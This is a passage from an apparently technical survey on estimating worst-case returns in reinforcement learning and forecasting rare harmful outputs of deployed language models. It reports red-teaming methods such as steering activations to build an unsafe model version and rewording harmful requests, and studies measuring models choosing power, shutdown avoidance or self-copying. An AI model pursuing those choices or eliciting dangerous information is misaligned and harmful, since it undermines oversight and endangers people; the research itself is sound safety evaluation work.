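| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL did worse than randomization | every share above zero |

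With the solver, ACCEL worked even when only one random level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With the sampled maximum, in Keys and Chests, the program picked distinguishing levels no more often than chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that these levels have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by accident. If it has only ever opened one of three chests, the estimated optimum is about 1 instead of nearly 3, and most of the regret is missing from the estimate. These errors hurt ACCEL more than PLR because ACCEL also made edited copies of the wrongly chosen levels.

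The maximum achievable return was much easier to estimate with the sampled maximum in the cheese mazes. Even a path of 128 steps returns 0.88, so any single success puts the estimate within 0.12 of the optimum. This suggests checking, in other environments, how close a first lucky success would be to the optimum.

Overestimating the optimum is harmful too. In another experiment, the program picked levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, which amounts to assuming that every level has the same optimum. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels then had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of random levels, and the agents learned very little. Similarly, Rutherford and colleagues found that one minus the success rate was an excellent score when they generated only solvable levels, but worked badly when they included impossible ones.

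The training methods were otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the estimate unusually well. However, the environments are small, and a team that could solve its environment exactly would have less need for a learning agent. The regret estimates were inexact even with the exact solver, because the agent's average return is noisy. A program that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret therefore also selects those where the agent was unlucky. PLR and ACCEL limit this by measuring the regret again whenever they replay a level.

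### Agents that aim for a target

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that keep their expected total return within a range set by the user, called an aspiration, instead of maximizing it. They do this because maximizing a flawed measure can lead to extreme behaviour. An agent with a moderate target has many acceptable policies, so it can prefer actions with low variance or few side effects.

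With a single measure, the agent needs two reference policies, one with the lowest expected return and one with the highest. Suppose these returns are 0 and 10 and the target is 5. The agent first picks any action. If that action can lead to expected returns between 6 and 10, the agent aims for 6. It then finds an action that can lead to an expected return below 5, say 4, and chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so the expected return is 5. The agent repeats this at every state with an updated target.

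The simplest agent of this kind just picks one of the reference policies at the start. To reach a target e, it follows the higher one with probability

(e − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)

where V_min and V_max are the estimated returns of the two policies. This version makes the effect of errors easy to calculate.

If the search misses the best policy, the agent can still hit its target. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, but the agent finds only one worth 6 and measures it correctly. To meet a target of 5, it follows that policy five times out of six and a policy worth 0 otherwise, which gives an expected return of 5. A target of 8 would wrongly look impossible, however, and if the user asks for "half of the maximum", the agent aims for 3 instead of 5.

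Measurement errors are worse because the agent misses the target without detecting it. Maximization bias tends to make the estimate of V_max too high, and the corresponding bias in minimization tends to make the estimate of V_min too low. Suppose the estimates are −1 and 11, while the true values are 0 and 10. With a target of 5, the errors cancel and the agent gets 5. With a target of 9, it gets only about 8.3. A target of 11 appears attainable, so the agent always follows the maximizing policy, which the design was meant to prevent.

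Dima and colleagues avoid these errors by assuming a known, finite environment in which no state can occur twice, so the agent can compute both values exactly. Their preliminary results suggest that learned values can also work with a single measure. Even with exact values, a target for the average doesn't rule out rare disasters like the ticket seller's.

### Upper bounds from the structure of the environment

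Evaluating a policy on new episodes can only give a lower limit on the maximum achievable return. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the environment. The simplest is the cap from the first section, r_max/(1 − γ). Computing it requires no search, but it assumes the best reward at every step, and r_max must be the true maximum reward, not the largest observed so far.

A relaxed problem usually gives a tighter upper bound. If we remove a restriction, such as the walls of a maze, every old policy is still available, so the best return cannot fall. The relaxed problem is useful if it is much easier to solve than the original. In our example, a Keys and Chests level has three chests, one of them completely enclosed by walls. The step counts behind the last three rows are invented for illustration.

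| Source of the estimate | Maximum achievable return |
|---|---|
| r_max/(1 − γ) | at most 1,000 |
| Episodes last 128 steps | at most 120 |
| There are only three chests | at most 3 |
| Relaxed problem without walls, chests opened at steps 8, 20 and 35 | at most 2.94 |
| Exact solver, chests opened at steps 12 and 30 | exactly 1.96 |
| Best episode so far, one chest opened at step 60 | at least 0.94 |

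Counting the chests improves the bound far more than refining the formula would. Calculating the bound as if there were no walls adds little here, because it doesn't account for the third chest being out of reach. The last row is a valid lower limit on the maximum return only because the maze has no randomness.

Relaxations that remove uncertainty can put the bound far above any achievable return. If the agent could choose the outcome of every random event, the bound for the lottery would be 500,000, although no policy averages more than 10. A milder relaxation lets the agent see information that is normally hidden. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, chosen by a coin toss, and the agent can open only one. A solver given the prize's location reports an optimum of 1 in each case, but no real policy can average more than ½, so the agent's average regret against the solver is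 always at least ½. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this irreducible regret and show that it weakens the minimax guarantee, because the program may keep choosing levels where the agent cannot improve.

When a team can't use an exact solver, it can report regret as a range. Suppose the agent in the Keys and Chests level averages 0.90. Its regret is at least 0.04, based on the best episode, and at most 2.04, based on the relaxed problem. Only the upper figure can support a claim that the agent is nearly optimal. Running more episodes of the same policy won't lower that figure, so the team needs a better policy or a tighter bound.

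## Returns that change as the agent learns

Suppose the training program updated the robot's policy after every ten of the 1,000 practice episodes, so the log covers 100 policies, and the largest loss of 30 came from an early policy that made the robot keep falling over. The sample maximum then describes a policy the robot no longer uses. The current policy has only ten episodes, and those will also be out of date after the next update. If none of the ten contained a violation, the 95% upper limit on the current policy's violation probability is 26% per episode, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 violation-free episodes of a single policy.

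Whether the older episodes are still useful depends on how much an update changes the losses.

### How much one update can change

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single update can change a policy's return, using simulated walking robots. They took 600 policies from training runs of three common algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO) and made 1,000 copies of each, updating each copy once on a different random batch of data. They ran every updated copy for 1,000 steps from the same starting state. The policies and the environment were deterministic, so the returns differed only because of the updates.

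For many policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value. If the risk stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one such collapse in ten updates would be about two in three. Policies with similar average returns had very different collapse rates.

The collapses were sudden. When Rahn and colleagues compared a successful and a failing update of the same policy, the two robots usually collected rewards at almost the same rate until one made a misstep and fell or got stuck. The researchers also trained new networks to imitate existing policies. On the Walker2d robot, the average return after an update correlated at 0.97 between originals and copies, but the collapse rate correlated at only 0.22. A safety team should test the exact network it plans to use, because a copy that performs equally well may be much more fragile.

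As a remedy, Rahn and colleagues tried rejecting bad updates. Their procedure samples the returns that could follow one more update from the current policy and from the proposed one, then compares the means of the worst tenth of each set. If the proposed policy does clearly worse, the procedure discards it. Over 40 updates, this reduced the collapse rate more than ordinary training did, but each proposed update required many extra runs.

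Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a method that needed less computation. They trained a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalized states where that distribution had high kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme outcomes contribute to the spread. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after single updates, averaged over ten training runs.

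| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalizing kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% on two robots but increased it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary PPO is already stable when its critic tracks the returns after updates. The correlation between the critic's estimates and those returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and 0.20 to 0.50 on the other three tasks. Four tasks are too few to establish this explanation, but the low correlations are a good reason not to rely on the critic to detect a bad update. The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of safety because unusually good returns raise it too.

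A training method can also favour policies that tolerate changes to their weights. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to trained networks and measured how much noise made half of the altered policies fail their task. Evolution strategies, which train a network by testing randomly altered copies of it, produced policies that tolerated more noise than PPO's in every setting compared, but PPO and its variants reached higher returns on HalfCheetah. The measure also gives little information about rare failures, because it is the noise level at which half of the copies fail.

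### Dependence between episodes

Episodes can depend on each other even when the policy is fixed. A loose joint, for example, may cause several bad episodes in a row before someone tightens it. The log then contains less information than the same number of independent episodes would.

The extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this for a sequence whose distribution doesn't change over time. If F(u) is the probability that a single loss is at most u, then for high u

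P(all n losses are at most u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

The largest of n dependent losses therefore behaves like the largest of nθ independent ones. The average number of exceedances in a cluster is 1/θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each value is the largest of three consecutive independent shocks. One huge shock produces three huge values, so θ = 1/3. With losses like these, the 59-run rule would require about 175 runs.

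Suppose the robot's 100 exceedances came from one fixed policy but in clusters of five, so θ = 0.2. The 1,000 episodes then carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. According to *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), k exceedances form about kθ independent clusters, here 20. If the team fits a GPD to the worst loss in each cluster and again gets ξ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.34 instead of 0.15. The 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the team can't rule out either a bounded loss or an infinite CVaR.

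Clustering doesn't change the expected number of violations. If the team expects 250 in the next million episodes, the violations will come in about 50 groups of five, with longer quiet periods between groups.

Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ. Buriticá and colleagues discuss a process in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a new random shock. If the shocks are normal, θ is 1 for the size of the values, even when φ = 0.9. If the shocks have a heavy tail with shape ξ (they use Student's t-distribution), then

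θ = 1 − |φ|^(1/ξ)

With φ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, θ is about 0.34. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 in both cases, but only the heavy-tailed process produces clusters of extremes, about three per cluster.

*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a simple estimate of θ, which is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances. This estimate depends on how long a gap must be to separate two clusters. It is also too low if a bad policy lasts for 50 episodes during training, because the large losses bunch together even if the episodes are independent. In *Statistics for Heteroscedastic Time Series Extremes*, Bücher and Jennessen (2022) propose an estimator that allows for changes in the distribution of losses, provided that they are gradual.

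### How many past updates to use

When the tail of the return distribution drifts, a team has to decide how many past updates to include in its estimate. Suppose it runs 100 episodes after each update and records how far each of the ten largest losses exceeds the eleventh-largest. Suppose also that the tail is exponential and its scale grows by 1% per update. The team estimates the scale for the next policy by averaging the excesses from the last w updates.

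The sampling error is about 1/√(10w) of the estimate. The average is also too low, because it includes older policies with smaller losses, and the shortfall is

1 − (1 − 1.01^(−w))/(0.01w)

| Updates in window | Exceedances | Sampling error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32% | 1% too low |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5% too low |
| 30 | 300 | 6% | 14% too low |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3% | 37% too low |

The longest window looks the most precise and is by far the most misleading. A standard 95% interval would extend about 6% either side of an estimate that is 37% too low, because the interval covers only sampling error. (Mixing policies also distorts the shape. Every policy has ξ = 0, but the method of moments would give about 0.07 for the 100-update window.)

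With m exceedances per update and growth g, the window with the smallest root-mean-square error is roughly

w = (2/(mg²))^(1/3)

That is about 13 updates here, with a total error of about 11%. Halving the error takes eight times as many episodes per update.

This formula requires knowing g, which may not be constant. If the agent is improving, old episodes make the estimate too high, which is safer but wastes performance. Sudden changes are worse than drift. If the last update doubles the scale, a ten-update window averages nine old policies with one new one, so it estimates 1.1 times the old scale instead of 2 times. Given the collapses that Rahn and colleagues found, the team should compare the latest batch with the rest of the window before averaging them.

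### Choosing a policy because its tail looks good

Suppose a team trains 20 policies, runs 1,000 episodes of each and picks the one with the smallest maximum loss. If all 20 have the same Pareto tail, the maximum loss in one policy's 1,000 episodes is typically about 38, but the smallest of the 20 maxima is typically about 17, while the true CVaR at level 0.999 is 63 for every policy.

If the team runs the chosen policy for another 1,000 episodes, the new maximum will exceed the old one with probability 20/21, or about 95%, because it stays below the old one only if it is the smallest of the 21 maxima. Without selection, the probability would be one half. As with the 1/(n + 1) rule, these probabilities don't depend on the shape of the tail.

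Choosing the policy with the lowest estimated loss causes the maximization bias described in the previous section, so that estimate tends to be too low. Real differences between policies reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the true values and the estimation errors are normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the chosen policy's apparent advantage comes from estimation error. The bias is larger for tail estimates than for averages because tail estimates have larger errors.

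Selection also breaks the guarantees that need no tail model. Under the 59-run rule, the maximum from a single policy's runs has just under a 5% chance of falling below the 95% quantile. Picking the smallest maximum from 20 identical policies raises that chance to 63%.

The team can restore the 95% confidence by running the chosen policy 59 more times and using only the new maximum, because the new runs played no part in the choice. Without new runs, the team would have needed a stricter limit for every candidate from the start, with 117 runs of each policy instead of 59. That is 1,160 extra runs in total, compared with 59 for retesting the chosen policy.

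Testing the winning policy on fresh data corrects for selection only once. If that policy fails and the team keeps testing others until one passes, the team is selecting again. If 20 unsafe policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### Tail models that change with time

A team can model how the tail changes instead of discarding old episodes. For example, it can let the parameters of the GPD depend on the update number or on another covariate, such as the robot's speed. Offshore engineers do this for storm waves. *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis* (2022) models waves in the northern North Sea with parameters that vary by direction and season. According to the paper, the shape parameter is the hardest to model this way, and a simple curve or even a constant should be enough for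 it.

*covXtreme* (2023), which presents software for such models, adds that ignoring the covariates often works at least as well when there is enough data for a high threshold. This makes sense for waves, because storms keep coming from the same directions. It doesn't carry over to training, because the agent doesn't go back to old policies, and the average tail of the returns in the log isn't the tail for the next policy. Assuming a constant ξ is also riskier in training than for waves, because the agent may learn a new way to fail.

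Another approach keeps ξ constant and lets only the frequency of extremes change. Bücher and Jennessen assume that for the i-th of n losses

P(loss i > x)/P(reference loss > x) → c(i/n) as x approaches the endpoint

The scedasis function c describes how common extremes are at each stage of the log. One can estimate c by counting exceedances of one high threshold in a moving window. One can also test for drift by checking whether exceedances accumulate at a steady rate. If 80% of them fall in the second half of a log, c probably isn't constant. But clusters can create the same pattern by chance, so Bücher and Jennessen use a resampling method that accounts for dependence between losses.

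If losses follow a Pareto distribution with ξ = ½, multiplying their scale by a multiplies the frequency of extremes by a². If the scale grows by 1% per update, losses are 2.7 times as large after 100 updates and extremes are 7.3 times as frequent. The scedasis model can describe this, but it can't describe the same growth in an exponential tail, because the ratio of two exponential tails with different scales goes to zero or infinity. The model also requires c to be continuous, so it can't describe sudden collapses.

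Stopping dangerous episodes early also makes it harder to tell whether a policy is becoming safer. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) considers records in which the largest values are cut off. The observed frequency of extremes then gives only the product of two functions, one for the true losses and one for the cut-offs. If large recorded losses become rarer during training, the policy may be safer, or the operators may be stopping episodes sooner.

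### Guarantees for the next policy

A model of past policies cannot be used to predict how the next one will perform without an assumption that connects them. One such assumption limits how much an update can change the outcome. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranks of past results, much as Wilks's method does. The threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the data, so the paper adds an offset that bounds the effect of the next update. If one update to a neural network can make a walking agent fall, a valid offset might be too large to be useful.

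*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much action probabilities can change. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and reweights that policy's data to estimate the expected loss of bolder policies. In a task with a single decision, if no action becomes more than β times as likely as under the safe policy, no disaster does either. The method raises β from a cautious value and stops before the estimated loss, plus an allowance for the untested case, exceeds the user's tolerance. It needs a bounded loss and an unchanging environment. The limit is weaker over long episodes because the factors multiply across decisions. With β = 1.1 and 100 decisions, a disaster could become almost 14,000 times as likely.

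Prinster and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over the possible logs. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for one that holds with high probability, whichever candidate the team picks. They estimate a high quantile of the largest amount by which the method underestimates any candidate's expected loss, and use it as the margin for every candidate. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the margin is 0.02, the team can choose any candidate with an estimated loss of 0.03 or less. Losses must again be bounded, and the guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

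Both methods control an expected loss. To limit disasters, the designer can set the loss to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, but a tolerance of one in a million would still require millions of episodes.

Some methods guarantee only a long-run average failure rate. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from one that holds after each update. Across 100 policies, a limit that fails in 5% of episodes on average could hold in every episode for 95 of them and fail in every episode for the other five.

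### Testing the forecasts during training

A team can also make a new CVaR forecast after every update and keep checking whether its forecasts are too low. Ordinary tests assume a fixed sample size, so running them repeatedly produces too many false alarms. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, developed a test for bank regulators that can be run after every loss without this problem.

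Before each episode, the team forecasts the quantile q and the CVaR c at level α. Afterwards it computes

X = max(loss − q, 0)/((1 − α)(c − q))

If q is correct and c isn't too low, X averages at most 1. The test starts with M = 1 and after every episode multiplies M by

1 − λ + λX

where the team chooses λ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the loss. This is like betting a fraction λ of one's money that the forecast is too low. By Ville's inequality, if all the forecasts are adequate, M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore stop and raise the alarm as soon as it does.

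At level 0.99 with λ = 0.003, each episode with a loss below q reduces M by 0.3%, while a loss that exceeds q by the forecast average excess, c − q, raises M by about 30%.

The losses don't have to be independent or come from one distribution, so the policy can change between episodes. Ruodu Wang, one of the test's developers, says the idea applies beyond banking. However, the 5% limit holds only if the quantile forecasts are correct. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes the need for these forecasts, but only when the losses either are independent and come from one distribution or follow a specific time-series model. A policy update could break either assumption.

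The test can be slow to detect forecasts that are too low. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies how many observations it needs. In a simplified version of that paper's calculation, the true average excess over the 0.99 quantile is twice the forecast and every excess equals the average. Even with the best constant λ, M then takes about 1,500 episodes to reach 20, or about 2,600 if the excesses are exponentially distributed. In 2,600 episodes, a team that updates its policy every 100 episodes would release 26 more policies.

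### Freezing the policy before measuring it

The most dependable response, as recommended earlier, is to freeze the policy and estimate the tail only from new episodes. The team also has to freeze everything else that affects the agent's behaviour, including its memory and any running averages that rescale its inputs. Using new episodes from a frozen policy removes drift between policies, and also removes selection bias if the team tests only one policy. The team still has to check for dependence between episodes and assume that the environment stays the same.

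Testing the policy on 1,000 new episodes after every update would take 100,000 episodes for 100 updates, and each policy's estimate would still come from only 1,000 episodes. It is more practical to estimate returns from a short window of recent episodes during training, when a rough estimate is often enough, and save the large test for policies the team intends to release. If the agent has to keep learning after release, the team can train a copy, freeze it, test it on new episodes and only then replace the old policy.

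## Forecasting the worst failures of a deployed model

A developer can test a language model on thousands of prompts before release, but users may then send it billions a day. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the model give dangerous instructions. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing all such prompts, while a billion daily prompts would include about 1,000 of them. If the test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean three million failures a day.

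### The probability of failure on one query

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the pass-or-fail result for each query with its elicitation probability p, the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This helps even when a test finds no failures, because a query with p = 1% is 10,000 times as likely to cause one as a query with p = 0.0001%.

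The values of p for n queries give three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the largest p. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has p = 1 in 100,000, no single query looks dangerous, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

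Safety benchmarks usually sample only one to three responses per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gave four models 90 safety-related prompts and sampled up to 100 responses to each. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts than in a test with three responses per prompt.

The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the average p, even if failures come in clusters. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure, as Broadwater's estimates per 100,000 responses for two of the models show:

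| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful responses and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma has 4, 11 or 2.5 times as many failures, depending on the definition of failure. These rates come from prompts chosen to test safety, so they are weak evidence about failures in ordinary traffic.

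### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast the largest p among n future queries from a much smaller test of m queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a risk score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Estimate from each score's rank what fraction of queries score higher. For the highest score this survival is about 1/m, for the second-highest 2/m, and so on.
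4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival against ψ, using only the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a survival of 1/n, read off ψ and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The score is −1.5 for p = 1%, 0 for p = 37% and 4.6 for p = 99%. It sends the upper bound, p = 1, to infinity, as Taleb and Cirillo's transformation does for bounded losses, so a tail model without an endpoint makes sense.

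A straight line means that ψ has an exponential tail, or ξ = 0 in the GPD, though the limit theorems also allow other values of ξ. Jones and colleagues motivate the straight line by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation, but evidence that the line fits has to come from tests.

Suppose the worst query in 1,000 has p = 1.1%, so ψ is about −1.5. If the log survival falls by 2 for each unit of ψ, then ψ is ln(100)/2 = 2.3 higher for queries 100 times rarer. The worst query in 100,000 then has ψ = 0.8, or p = 64%. If the log survival falls by 4 per unit, ψ rises by only 1.15, and p is 24%.

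If the slope is a, multiplying n by 100 divides −ln p by 100^(1/a). At a billion queries, the two slopes give p = 99.5% and p = 87%.

The difference between 64% and 24% matters because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. If the tail is exactly exponential, even an efficient estimate from the ten highest scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope.

### How accurate the forecasts were

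The main tests covered 19 topics on which a model could reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. For each topic, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries seeking that information. They computed the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled responses. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

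The experiments forecast the worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ, which makes −ln p log-normal. That fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most dangerous ones.

| Worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
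| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who sees a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these large misses.

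The gap between the methods was wider for the behaviour frequency, where the average errors were 0.8 and 3.7 orders of magnitude. The survival function falls so quickly as the score rises that a small error in an extreme quantile becomes a large error in the estimated frequency.

A model can give the same information in many ways, so testing for one particular answer is a narrow measure of harm. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that reused the largest p in the test set.

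They also tested forecasts of misaligned choices. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and p was the probability of the misaligned option. The Gumbel-tail method's average error on individual questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Where no system prompt in the test set had p above 50%, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. About 24% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low, compared with roughly 90% of the log-normal ones.

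These errors are small partly because the true values were often large, and two probabilities near 1 can't differ by an order of magnitude. For averages over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can take actions.

The forecasts helped guide the search for dangerous prompts. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the worst-query risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

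None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 900. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a factor of a million, so the line would have to stay straight far beyond any tested range. There were also few tests at the largest sizes, because a deployment set of 50,000 or more left room for only one split of each topic's 100,000 queries.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Estimating p by repeated sampling is expensive when failures are rare. If p is 1 in 10,000, an estimate with a 10% standard error takes about a million responses to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample from an altered, unsafe version of the model that fails often, then correct for how much more likely it is to give each response:

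p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × P_target(xᵢ)/P_unsafe(xᵢ)

Here x₁, …, xₖ are responses from the unsafe model, and h is 1 if a language-model judge classifies the response as harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the original model, but the unsafe version gives a harmful response half the time, or about 250 times in 500 responses. If each of these harmful responses is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate of p is 250/(5,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred responses from the original model would contain no failure 95% of the time.

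To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues average the model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model is writing. A larger multiple produces more failures, but also responses that the original model would hardly ever give. They therefore blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's and switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the multiple, the blend and the switching point through a search on 10% of the queries.

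In tests, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

The formula is unbiased, but an individual estimate can be far off, as with Thomas and colleagues' weighted returns in the mountain car task. If the unsafe version rarely gives one kind of harmful response that the original gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. The smallest estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which are too few to confirm a value such as 5 × 10⁻¹².

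The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a special attack, that led to at least one harmful response in those ordinary samples.

| Model | One response, always the likeliest next word | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

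At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its responses, but someone should read a sample of the flagged responses before relying on the other figures.

Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so an outside tester with ordinary access can't use it in this form. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This concern is modest for text that only a judge reads, but serious for an agent that can operate real equipment. Even if importance sampling gives a precise p for each of 1,000 test queries, testers still have to extrapolate from those to billions of queries.

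### Where the forecast errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into three parts:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds of input

**Rank noise** is present even if the tail is exactly straight. The method assigns the highest of M test scores a survival of 1/(M + 1), but its true survival varies from one test set to the next. When the forecast uses the ten highest scores, this noise makes it too high on average, for two reasons. The value 1/(M + 1) is correct for the average survival but not for the average of its logarithm, so the method treats the top scores as more common than they typically are. The method also fits log survival as a function of score and then inverts the line to predict score from log survival, which makes the forecast rise too fast as survival falls.

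When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected highest score for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. In the worked example with a slope of 2, the average forecast score corresponds to p = 85%, while the average highest score corresponds to 71%. This upward bias fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high more often than too low.

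Different estimates of the survival can remove the bias but not the noise. With 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the typical error on a straight tail is about 3.2 times the tail's scale, the same error as misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. The best possible rule of this kind, using the same ten scores, would still have an error of about 2.3 times the scale.

**Curvature** is the error from a tail that bends. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. Suppose the log survival in the worked example falls by 2 per unit of ψ up to the worst query in 1,000, and by only 1 per unit after that. The worst query in 100,000 then has p = 96% instead of 64%.

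**Missing kinds of input** are those too rare for the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If a kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the probability that it is absent from M test inputs but present among N deployment inputs is

(1 − ε)^M × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

If one input in 100,000 is of a particular kind, there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 inputs will include none of that kind and a deployment of a million will include at least one. If such inputs are much more dangerous than the rest, the forecast will be too low, and we can't tell from the test by how much. Fitting a GPD instead of a line can reduce the curvature error, but it can't correct for inputs missing from the test, just as the robot's fitted tail couldn't account for collisions missing from the log.

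Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in a public chat collection. The risk score came from the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, six from Qwen3 and five from Gemma 3, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts and each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

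But the direction of the error can change with the size of the test. In a related experiment with the smallest Qwen3 model and deployments ten times as large as the test, the average forecast was 2.5 scale units too low with 1,000 test prompts and 3.4 too high with 25,000. The larger experiment drew 250,000 deployment prompts, with repeats, from a collection of only 121,097, so the highest score couldn't keep growing. This probably explains part of the change.

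### When users send different inputs

All the forecasts so far assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

Even small changes in wording can change p by many orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimate of p for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence that p is low for other wordings of the same request.

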